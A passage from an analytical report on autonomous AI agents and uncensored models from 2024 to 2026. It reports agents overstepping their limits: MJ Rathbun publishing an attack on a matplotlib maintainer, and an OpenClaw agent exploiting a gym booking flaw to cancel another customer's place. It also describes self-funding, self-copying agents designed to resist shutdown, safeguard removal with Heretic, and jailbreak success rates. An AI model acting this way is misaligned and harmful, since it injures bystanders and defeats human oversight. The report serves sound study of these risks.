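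Lazar is especially concerned about how agents interact. GOAT's rise began partly with an exchange between Truth Terminal and another AI account, Fi, and the coin-promoting bots then amplified it. Testing each program separately would not have revealed what they would do together. He expects agents to find weaknesses in financial systems much as hackers find them in software, and to cause sudden crashes like those that followed the introduction of high-speed trading programs.

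He does not want governments to ban such agents. He thinks a ban would be hard to enforce and would prevent useful ones, such as a financial adviser that works only for its client. He prefers open research and small experiments, which might work as a "societal inoculation" by exposing weaknesses while the stakes are low. But an experiment may harm people who never agreed to it. Those who bought GOAT at $0.85 were at least gambling knowingly, unlike the hacker's victims.

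Ayrey defends experiments like his own by arguing that a large and varied population of mostly benevolent AIs would be safer than a few built by big companies, because the good ones would counteract the bad. His research lab, Upward Spiral, works on training models with what he calls pro-social values. It had raised $500,000 from investors, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*. Like Hartford and Weidmann, he distrusts having a handful of companies decide how models behave.

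The theory is most plausible for ideas and public debate, where people can answer a bad argument with a better one. It is much weaker for theft or fraud, because having many honest agents does not get stolen money back.

### Spore.fun and the Automaton

Other developers wanted agents that would survive without someone like Ayrey. On Spore.fun, a 2024 project, agents had to earn money before they could reproduce. Qu and colleagues describe them as evolving and competing in a shared environment, but note that most agents of this kind have only one source of income, usually issuing a memecoin. They depend on speculators, and one change in a platform's rules could cut off their income.

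In February 2026 Sigil Wen published the Automaton, free software for creating an agent that pays for its own computing or stops. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, complains that the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server. It argues that developers have not let the minds they built act for themselves, even though those minds can think independently. On this view, an agent that could pay for its own computer could also maintain, improve and copy itself without a human.

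The person who launches an Automaton gives it a name and a first instruction. The program creates a wallet and uses it to open an account with a computing service. It then runs in a loop much like Auto-GPT's, but also gives the model the agent's current balance in each round. The agent can write and run programs, register web addresses and make payments. A separate process checks the balance at regular intervals, even when the main loop is idle.

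The balance determines how the agent runs. With enough money, it uses one of the best available models. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. Close to zero, it does as little as possible except look for income, and at zero it stops. If it does well, it can rent another machine, fund a new wallet, write a first instruction for a copy of itself and start the copy. The copy must then earn enough to cover its own costs. According to the documentation, copies that earn more should last longer and produce more copies, as in natural selection. An Automaton can also rewrite its own code while running, but the software logs all changes and limits how fast the agent can make them.

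Every Automaton and every copy receives a constitution with three laws, and the earlier ones take priority:

1. Never harm people, deceive them, steal or break into systems, even if the alternative is to run out of money. When in doubt, do not act.
2. Earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, without spam or scams.
3. Never lie about being an AI or about its actions, and let its creator inspect everything, but do not obey strangers.

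These rules go well beyond the warning that Richards attached to Auto-GPT's continuous mode. The agent cannot edit them, but anyone who downloads the software can, because its licence allows people to change it. Even an unaltered constitution works only as far as the model follows it. The design also gives the agent a reason to break the first two laws. An agent that has almost run out of money looks for "any path to revenue", and some of the paths open to a weak agent may be dishonest. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing steady income could drift into spam, phishing or other fraud if these pay better than legitimate work, without its maker intending it. They expect good safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

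The Automaton is also less independent than its documentation suggests. It runs on Conway Cloud, a service from the same project, and Wen wrote in a note to users that he had bought more servers. The service supplies models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with the open-weight Kimi. Wen could shut down the servers, and the three American companies could withdraw their models. The agent's creator can also add money to its wallet, so an Automaton that keeps running may not be earning anything.

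### Whether any agent has covered its own costs

There is no good evidence that any agent has supported itself for long. Truth Terminal received far more money than a bot of its kind probably costs to run, but much of it came from Andreessen's grant and from people who sent tokens in the hope of publicity, which was a little like buying advertising. Ayrey still held the wallet and ran the bot. The Automaton's documentation explains how an agent should support itself but gives no example of one that has.

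Qu and colleagues set out what an agent would have to achieve. Over a given period, its expected revenue, E[R], must at least equal its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(computers) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term, the cost of failed attempts, can be the largest. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent would need about 40 attempts for each paid job. If each attempt cost $5, the job would have to pay $200 for the agent to break even. Newer models fail less often, which lowers this cost.

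One of their examples comes closer to breaking even. A developer reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, estimates that running its M2.5 model as an agent costs about a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would make about $32 a week before paying for tools, hosting and failed attempts. However, the income and cost figures come from different systems, and one good week does not show that the income would last.

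In March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks, based on tests in which each agent did one isolated job. They were more cautious in the April version, where they found only "limited evidence" that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions and noted that few tests measured both what an agent earned and what it spent.

The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports on a study of more than 1,900 commercial projects that combined AI agents with cryptocurrency. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, although the projects' tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion. Token holders as a group lost $191.7 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. So far, the main financial harm seems to have come from people selling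 tokens in the agents' names.

### Agents that nobody can stop

Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running over the long term by obtaining the resources it needs, without continuing human help. They describe four levels of progress toward self-sovereignty, with agents harder to shut down at each level.

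| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, while a person supplies its money and accounts | Close the program or its accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the computer it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself with other hosting companies | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its methods and code when conditions change | As for level 3, but it adapts to the countermeasures |

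Truth Terminal was at level 1. The Automaton is designed to earn money, copy itself and modify itself, but one company can stop every copy as long as they all run on Conway Cloud.

At Level 3, an agent's survival depends on whether it starts new copies faster than hosting companies remove them. Suppose ten copies are running and together they start three new ones a day. If hosting companies remove four a day, the agent is gone in ten days. If they remove only two, the number of copies keeps growing, and closing any one account makes little difference.

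The paper responds to several arguments that such agents will never matter. Developers might not want an agent they cannot control, but one that depends on no single platform could be more profitable, and some people would release one as an experiment. Cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but not impossible. Legal threats deter people who can be found and who care about the penalty, but not those who are anonymous or malicious. Even a few agents could do serious damage, as a few early computer viruses did.

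All four answers rest on the same reasoning as the unilateralist's curse, since most developers' restraint does not help if one goes ahead. They give convincing reasons to expect that somebody will try, but much less evidence about whether the attempt would work. The paper's evidence on earnings suggests that in early 2026 it usually would not. Many websites also ban automated accounts or ask for proof of identity, which a wallet cannot provide.

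Allen and colleagues reach a similar view of what they call unstoppable autonomous agents. They write that somebody could launch one deliberately, perhaps maliciously, or an ordinary agent could escape from its sandbox and copy itself. They cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same computer. Copying to outside servers was harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models managed many of the steps, such as renting a server, but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Those tests used models from early 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

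For agents that handle cryptocurrency, Allen and colleagues recommend controls that work before or during an incident, because a bad reputation comes too late to protect the first victims and an anonymous operator can start again. A payment system could cap an agent's spending, limit how often it makes transactions and suspend it automatically if it spends much faster than usual. An operator who wants an unstoppable agent will not add these limits, so the services the agent uses would have to impose them.

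It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's transactions. American financial rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency or transmit it for others, and an agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly may never use such a business. Regulators would then look for whoever operates the agent. Ayrey clearly operated Truth Terminal, but Allen and colleagues doubt that the rules would reach anyone if no human directed the agent's transactions. Qu and colleagues suggest letting courts sue such an agent and seize its funds, while also keeping the people who launched it or profited from it liable, so that nobody could use the agent to avoid liability.

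## 2026: OpenClaw and the agent that attacked a software maintainer

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent software that spread at record speed in early 2026, had a more modest purpose than the Automaton. It is a free personal assistant that people run on their own or rented computers and talk to through a messaging app. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 as a weekend project. He used several names for it, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

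Users sent the assistant messages on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it managed their calendars, sorted their email, ran programs and browsed the web. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, it gained 25,000 stars on GitHub in a single day. Fortune (2026) reports that it had passed 145,000 stars by early February, close to the total Auto-GPT eventually reached, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project.

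Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account of setting up the software, describes OpenClaw as a set of written instructions, a connector that links a language model to services such as email, and a timer. The operator can choose a commercial model such as Claude or an open-weight model. The timer matters most for supervision because it lets an agent start on a schedule, work for a while and stop, day after day, with nobody watching. The maker of ChaosGPT, by contrast, started a run and recorded it on a screen.

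Seven text files hold the instructions. One of them, SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality, and the operator can write it in plain English. The model remembers nothing between sessions, so the software gives it these files again each time. OpenClaw's standard *SOUL.md template* includes the lines "You're becoming someone" and "This file is yours to evolve". Under this template, the agent is allowed to rewrite its own personality but is supposed to tell the user when it does. If the operator ignores those messages, the agent can end up following instructions that no human has read.

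The July 2026 version of the template also contained the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". By November OpenClaw had replaced this with an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody had asked for. The operator or the agent can delete either rule, since it is only a sentence in a text file.

### Moltbook and the 54% estimate

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of them ran on OpenClaw. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days and were soon writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. They discussed their own consciousness, founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans, and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

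The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media reported that people could also use the exposed system to post as any agent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February.

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to work out how much of the forum was human work. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments breaks the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated

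CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second, with the rest in between.

Li's 54% is the share of accounts classed as "human-influenced" after excluding the 82% of Moltbook accounts that posted fewer than five times. The label covers owners who tell a real agent to post something, as well as people pretending to be agents. The figure has been wrongly circulated as an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

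*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove human influence. An agent's timing may also vary because it replies when another agent mentions it, reaches a posting limit, or stops when its owner shuts the laptop. Suppose an agent posts at four-hour intervals four times in a row, then goes 44 hours without posting because the laptop is shut. The average gap is 12 hours and the standard deviation is 16, so the CoV is 1.33. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, although its owner did nothing except shut the laptop and later reopen it.

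The main check on the method was the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents with active human users to return first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours did have irregular timing. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to agents that resumed without waiting for their owners, which is hard to reconcile with a reset that affected every agent. Li acknowledges the lack of posts with known authorship as a limitation.

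The evidence about the posts that made headlines is better. Li traced six popular themes, including the religion and the manifestos, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous, and four of the themes showed strong signs of human involvement. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the outage to 0.06% after it. Li also found that four accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote roughly a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day.

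So people were steering at least some of the agents that alarmed the public, but nobody knows how many. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on the forum, compares Moltbook's agents to programmable personas, because humans write the files that shape their behaviour. It adds that some operators probably give exact directions while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. It was also unclear how much a human was steering MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a software maintainer two weeks after Moltbook opened.

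### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteer maintainers, including an engineer named Scott Shambaugh, look after it and decide which changes to accept.

On the evening of 10 February 2026, MJ Rathbun began 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub under the account name crabby-rathbun. It sent matplotlib a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that was supposed to make the software slightly faster. Shambaugh saw from the account's website that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the request.

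Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions, because reviewing them takes up volunteers' time. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and an agent would not benefit from the lesson. Shambaugh could have fixed the problem himself in less time than he spent describing it and measuring the possible gain, but he left it for a new programmer.

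Eight hours into its run, on 11 February, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, it had gone through his earlier contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, and accused him of selfishness. The agent linked to the post in a comment under the closed request. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

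Shambaugh started writing a reply the same day. The agent published an apology before its 59 hours were over, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. Willison thought this episode was much worse than one in December, when agents in a project called AI Village sent well-known programmers time-wasting "acts of kindness".

Later that week the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up, and the reporter apologised. By Shambaugh's rough estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked to its post and not to his. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers.

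In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anybody. A reader commented under Shambaugh's post that he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on those grounds, but the maintainers had not yet reached that conclusion when he rejected it. A rule against unsupervised agents also saves work only if maintainers can apply it without first studying the code.

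The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

### The operator's account

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh quotes and examines the operator's statement. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's task was to find bugs, fix them and submit the results.

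The operator ran the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote to. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT by closing one account. But a provider that handled only some of MJ Rathbun's requests would have been less likely to notice a problem, and if it had cut the agent off, the agent could have carried on with another company's model.

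The operator supervised the agent very little. The operator told it to set its own reminders for almost everything and to keep a blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said these replies were five to ten words long, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

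Shambaugh points out that the operator does not explain in the statement why they left the agent running for six more days. The apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was also half-hearted: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". The operator also wrote the agent a farewell, saying they both had good intentions.

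### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it, or prompted a chatbot to write it, and posed as an agent.

The best evidence for the first explanation is the pattern of activity. In a separate post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh reports that the agent worked at regular intervals day and night. It researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have, and the posts contained factual errors typical of a language model. They also read like AI writing, while the operator's posts had spelling mistakes, a distinct voice and a different type of apostrophe. A troll would probably have attacked more people and had less reason to publish an apology.

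This makes a human author unlikely, but it is weaker evidence on whether the operator gave the order. The operator could have done so with one short message at any point in the 59 hours. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do such a thing unprompted, but noted that it was also trivial to make one do it. The operator's denial can't settle the matter, because the operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down their role, and no outsider has seen the agent's records beyond its activity on GitHub.

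Shambaugh lists several possible motives for ordering the attack, including curiosity, ideology and a wish for attention. Money was another possible motive, since somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News. But he thinks outsiders probably created the coin, as with most of the tokens named after Truth Terminal.

In support of the third explanation, that a human posed as the agent, Shambaugh notes that no agent had made such an attack before and cites the 54% figure as a sign that people often pose as bots. Li's result does not support that reading, so the case for a human impostor is even weaker than he allowed. A month later, he still considered the operator's story "more probable than not".

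### Where the personality came from

If the agent did act by itself, its SOUL.md file was probably a major influence. The file opened by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, to push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and to champion free speech. The file also prohibited being unpleasant (in coarser words) and leaking private information, with everything else "fair game".

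Shambaugh thinks the file's origin lies somewhere between two possibilities. The operator may have written it more or less as published, which would make the attack a foreseeable result of carelessness, or the agent may have made itself more combative over time by editing the file. The misspelt lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", sound human, but many of the others sound like AI. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on.

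Many of the lines that sound like AI have a simpler explanation. OpenClaw's documentation includes a ready-made request that users can paste in to give a bland agent more personality. It asks the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md with strong opinions, short answers, humour, swearing and a habit of calling things out. Six of the nine "core truths" in MJ Rathbun's file follow this request, some almost word for word, and a seventh resembles a line in the standard template. The documentation doesn't date the request, but if it was available by early February, most of the file could be explained without a hostile author or a long process of drift. The remaining two are the ones whose origin the operator could not explain.

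The same recipe tells the agent to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook. That could easily include an instruction to ask before acting in public, and MJ Rathbun's file had no such instruction. The recipe may not be the reason, since the operator was also telling the agent not to ask questions. OpenClaw's guide does warn users that a personality "is not permission to be sloppy" and should suit the places where the agent posts.

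### Harm without a harmful instruction

MJ Rathbun, whose goal was helpful, damaged a stranger's reputation within hours, while ChaosGPT had achieved almost nothing with its openly murderous goal. This is partly because models had improved a great deal in three years. In 2023 agents could barely finish a web search, but by 2026 they could look up a person's history, write a persuasive article about it and publish it.

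By the operator's account, nobody had to remove any safety training either. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training). A blogger he quotes, Theahura, called the file "a very tame configuration". Shambaugh does not name the models the agent used, so it may have used an uncensored one, but nothing in the operator's statement suggests that it did.

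Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if a user asked for one on their websites. A reader of his blog doubted that this meant much, because a user would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination rather than a smear. If the agent acted alone, the model received no harmful request that it could refuse. It had a role, a setback and permission to respond freely. Shambaugh thinks the model was playing its assigned role, and that people on the internet who see themselves that way often lash out when someone rejects their work.

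The post did limited damage. Shambaugh told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider it libellous and that it had not upset him personally. He was keener than before on his volunteer work. He was unsure at first whether the account belonged to an agent, but by the time the attack appeared he had worked out that its author was a program and not an obsessive who might come to his house. He also had the time and skill to answer it in public, and many people would have neither. He worries most about somebody deliberately using a hundred such agents, which would need no better technology than MJ Rathbun's.

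He also thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, since an agent that can do this by accident can certainly do it on request. Future victims are in danger either way, but the answer does matter for prevention. A rule requiring operators to approve public posts would prevent attacks that result from negligence, but a malicious operator would approve the post.

### What a project's rules can do

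Matplotlib already required human involvement before the attack. This rule let Shambaugh close the request quickly, but it had no force outside the project, and the agent continued the argument on its own blog.

The rule also works only when maintainers can tell they are dealing with an agent. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, because this one identified itself on its website and did not write like a human. He expects writing style to become a less useful clue as models improve. An operator could also evade the rule by giving the agent a human name and not disclosing on its website that it is an agent. Shambaugh said poor contributions made with AI had already increased several times over, though most still came from people using chatbots or agents rather than from agents working unsupervised.

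Shambaugh wants laws that make agents identify themselves, make operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. To find MJ Rathbun's operator, he would have needed a court order for GitHub's records and probably another for an email provider's, and even those might not have revealed a name. He thinks the makers of models, the makers of agent software and operators should all share responsibility for preventing harm. Because OpenClaw is open source and can run on open-weight models, he thinks no single company could impose limits on someone determined to misuse it.

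### Later cases

In the same month as the attack, a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on a dating site for agents and was screening possible matches. He had told it to explore such platforms but had not asked it to find him a partner. He said the profile did not represent him accurately. The agent mostly inconvenienced its own operator.

In an Australian case that became public in August 2026, an agent harmed someone who had nothing to do with it. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Sharma (2026) describes how a man named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It tested the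 system, found that it could cancel other customers' reservations and removed the person at the top of the list, which put Andrew third.

The agent told Andrew what it had done. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it replied, according to Information Age, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The booking system had not checked whether the person cancelling a place held it, and it offered no equally easy way to restore someone.

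The press called this Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack, though the harm was the loss of one place in a queue. The account comes largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, so some caution is sensible. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, treated the report as an example of a risk it had already warned about, in which an agent completes a task in a way its user neither intended nor approved.

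The gym case fills a gap in the evidence from MJ Rathbun because the model was Claude, a closed model with extensive safety training, and nobody had given the agent a combative personality. Andrew also seems to have paid more attention than MJ Rathbun's operator, since he read the agent's report and tried to reverse the damage. But the agent had already acted, because it treated a question about whether it could move him up the list as permission to try.

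Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) sets the case beside much more serious incidents that AI companies had disclosed with their own agents. Minor cases involving ordinary users are harder to count. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The observatory collects users' reports from X about all kinds of AI systems, so many of its cases do not involve hobbyists' agents. The total also depends on how many people use agents and how readily they complain about them in public. A victim who does not know that an agent was involved, like the gym customer who lost a place, would have no reason to report anything.

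## 2026: harm, legitimate use and the dispute over hosting uncensored models

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models, or how often they do harm with them. A downloaded model works without an internet connection, and its developer cannot monitor what users ask it, as NPR points out. Download counts are a poor measure of use, partly because a single copy behind a website may serve thousands of visitors. Harm can seldom be traced to a particular model either, since nothing in a fraudulent email shows which model wrote it.

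The strongest evidence comes from services built on uncensored models and from the advertisements and advice that criminals post on their forums. Users' claims about themselves are weaker evidence. Tests by journalists and researchers reliably show what a model will answer, but they don't show that anyone has used the answer to commit a crime.

### Services and criminal forums

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of uncensored models in cybercrime. The researchers could not test every language model on Hugging Face, which held about 700,000 in June 2024. Installing them all on a single computer, at ten minutes each, would have taken more than 13 years.

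Instead, the researchers looked at where each model came from. A model's page often lists the earlier model and the training data its maker used, even when it has no information about safeguards. If the data came from a collection known to be full of toxic material, the new model probably lacks safeguards too. The researchers mapped 17,104 models and their datasets, linking those that people had fine-tuned, merged, compressed or copied from others. They labelled 1,218 models and 171 datasets themselves and trained a program to label the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers checked 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, which suggests that less than about 4% of the models identified were mislabelled.

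Their definition is broader than the hobbyists' because it covers any model without proper safeguards. The most downloaded model in the study, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral published without moderation. Nobody had removed safeguards from it, and many of the people who downloaded it probably wanted a starting point for their own fine-tuning. The study's total is therefore not comparable with the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted.

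Lin and colleagues then searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications and the 543 models behind them. Of those models, 173 were uncensored, and they powered 52 of the applications. The team found another 229 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models. Some services offered erotic role-play or unrestricted chat, and others offered help with hacking or malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month, which would bring in about $280,000 a month if all of them paid. At least a quarter of the open models behind the web applications were used in ways their licences prohibited.

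On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions and shared scripts for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that criminals sell to one another. An earlier study of 212 criminal AI services found that some of them used uncensored models.

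This is good evidence that criminals want uncensored models and build services on them, but it is mostly about supply. Listings and applications are weak evidence of how many people lost money or had their computers attacked. Lin and colleagues also define cybercrime broadly, including sexual role-play and sexual storytelling as well as hacking and malicious code. Sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries, and Hartford gave it as one of his reasons for making uncensored models. But the study also found role-play that involved children, which his argument does not cover.

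Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security expert who thought that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation was still poor and that attackers still lacked the skill to achieve what they wanted. In the same article, Roye Bass, a ransomware researcher at the security company Halcyon, said criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen account keys could now download a capable open-weight model and build their own.

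### Users' claims and journalists' tests

In May 2026 NPR reported several accounts of how people use models that never refuse. Users on X said they had generated pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another member recommended Heretic. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, a person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a well-known American building.

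The last claim is the most alarming and the hardest to assess. People in such chat rooms have reasons to boast, and the word "uncensored" does not identify a model. The forum exchange is better evidence, because the person was asking for practical help and had no obvious reason to invent the plan. It shows that Heretic has reached people who intend fraud, but it does not show whether the scam calls took place.

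The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article, describes a test by the Financial Times and the security company Alice. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused, including one about a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

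The article does not report whether an expert checked the answers, or how much the answers added to what a person could find in a library. Alice also sells security services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the test confirms that people without specialist skills can now remove safeguards.

Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, that others had downloaded these 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The speed matters more than the download total, which does not distinguish legitimate use from harmful use. If a hobbyist can alter a model the day it is released, its developer has almost no time to find and fix a weakness first.

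Ordinary chatbots do not always refuse either. NPR notes that people have used popular ones, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence. The American law firm Akerman cites a 2026 study in which one AI model got past the safeguards of others through conversation 97% of the time. The harm uncensored models add is the harm people do with them beyond what they would have done with ChatGPT or a search engine. None of these sources measures that added harm. It is probably largest among people who lack the patience or skill to trick a closed model, and among those who fear an AI company will report them.

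### GLM-5.3

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so the damage an uncensored model can do depends on how capable the original was. In 2023 ChaosGPT got no further than web searches and tweets. By the summer of 2026, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that wrote working cyberattacks.

The Chinese company Z.ai had trained that model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it. OpenAI had taken nine months to release all of GPT-2, a much weaker model that struggled to write a coherent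 story.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit security flaws grew faster than Z.ai had planned. The company had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model also scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks, a gain the company had not intended.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, each model tried to write a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for known bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages.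 GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 managed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had both scored zero.

Z.ai reported a much higher ExploitBench score of 54.4%, according to Baptista and Chen. The benchmark has several levels of success and Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which probably explains most of the gap.

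An exploit for a known bug usually works only against people who have not updated their software. But Vonk also describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, however, American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, could not produce the most serious kind of exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41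 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

GLM-5.3 came with weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Stokel-Walker reports that after the researchers removed the safeguards altogether, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. According to Vonk, the removal cost about $1,200. Publishing an uncensored GLM-5.3 therefore gives skilled attackers little that the original did not, but it saves less skilled ones some money and effort. Most of the added risk came from the decision to release the weights, which was made by a company, Z.ai, and not by a hobbyist.

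Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Twelve days earlier, however, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

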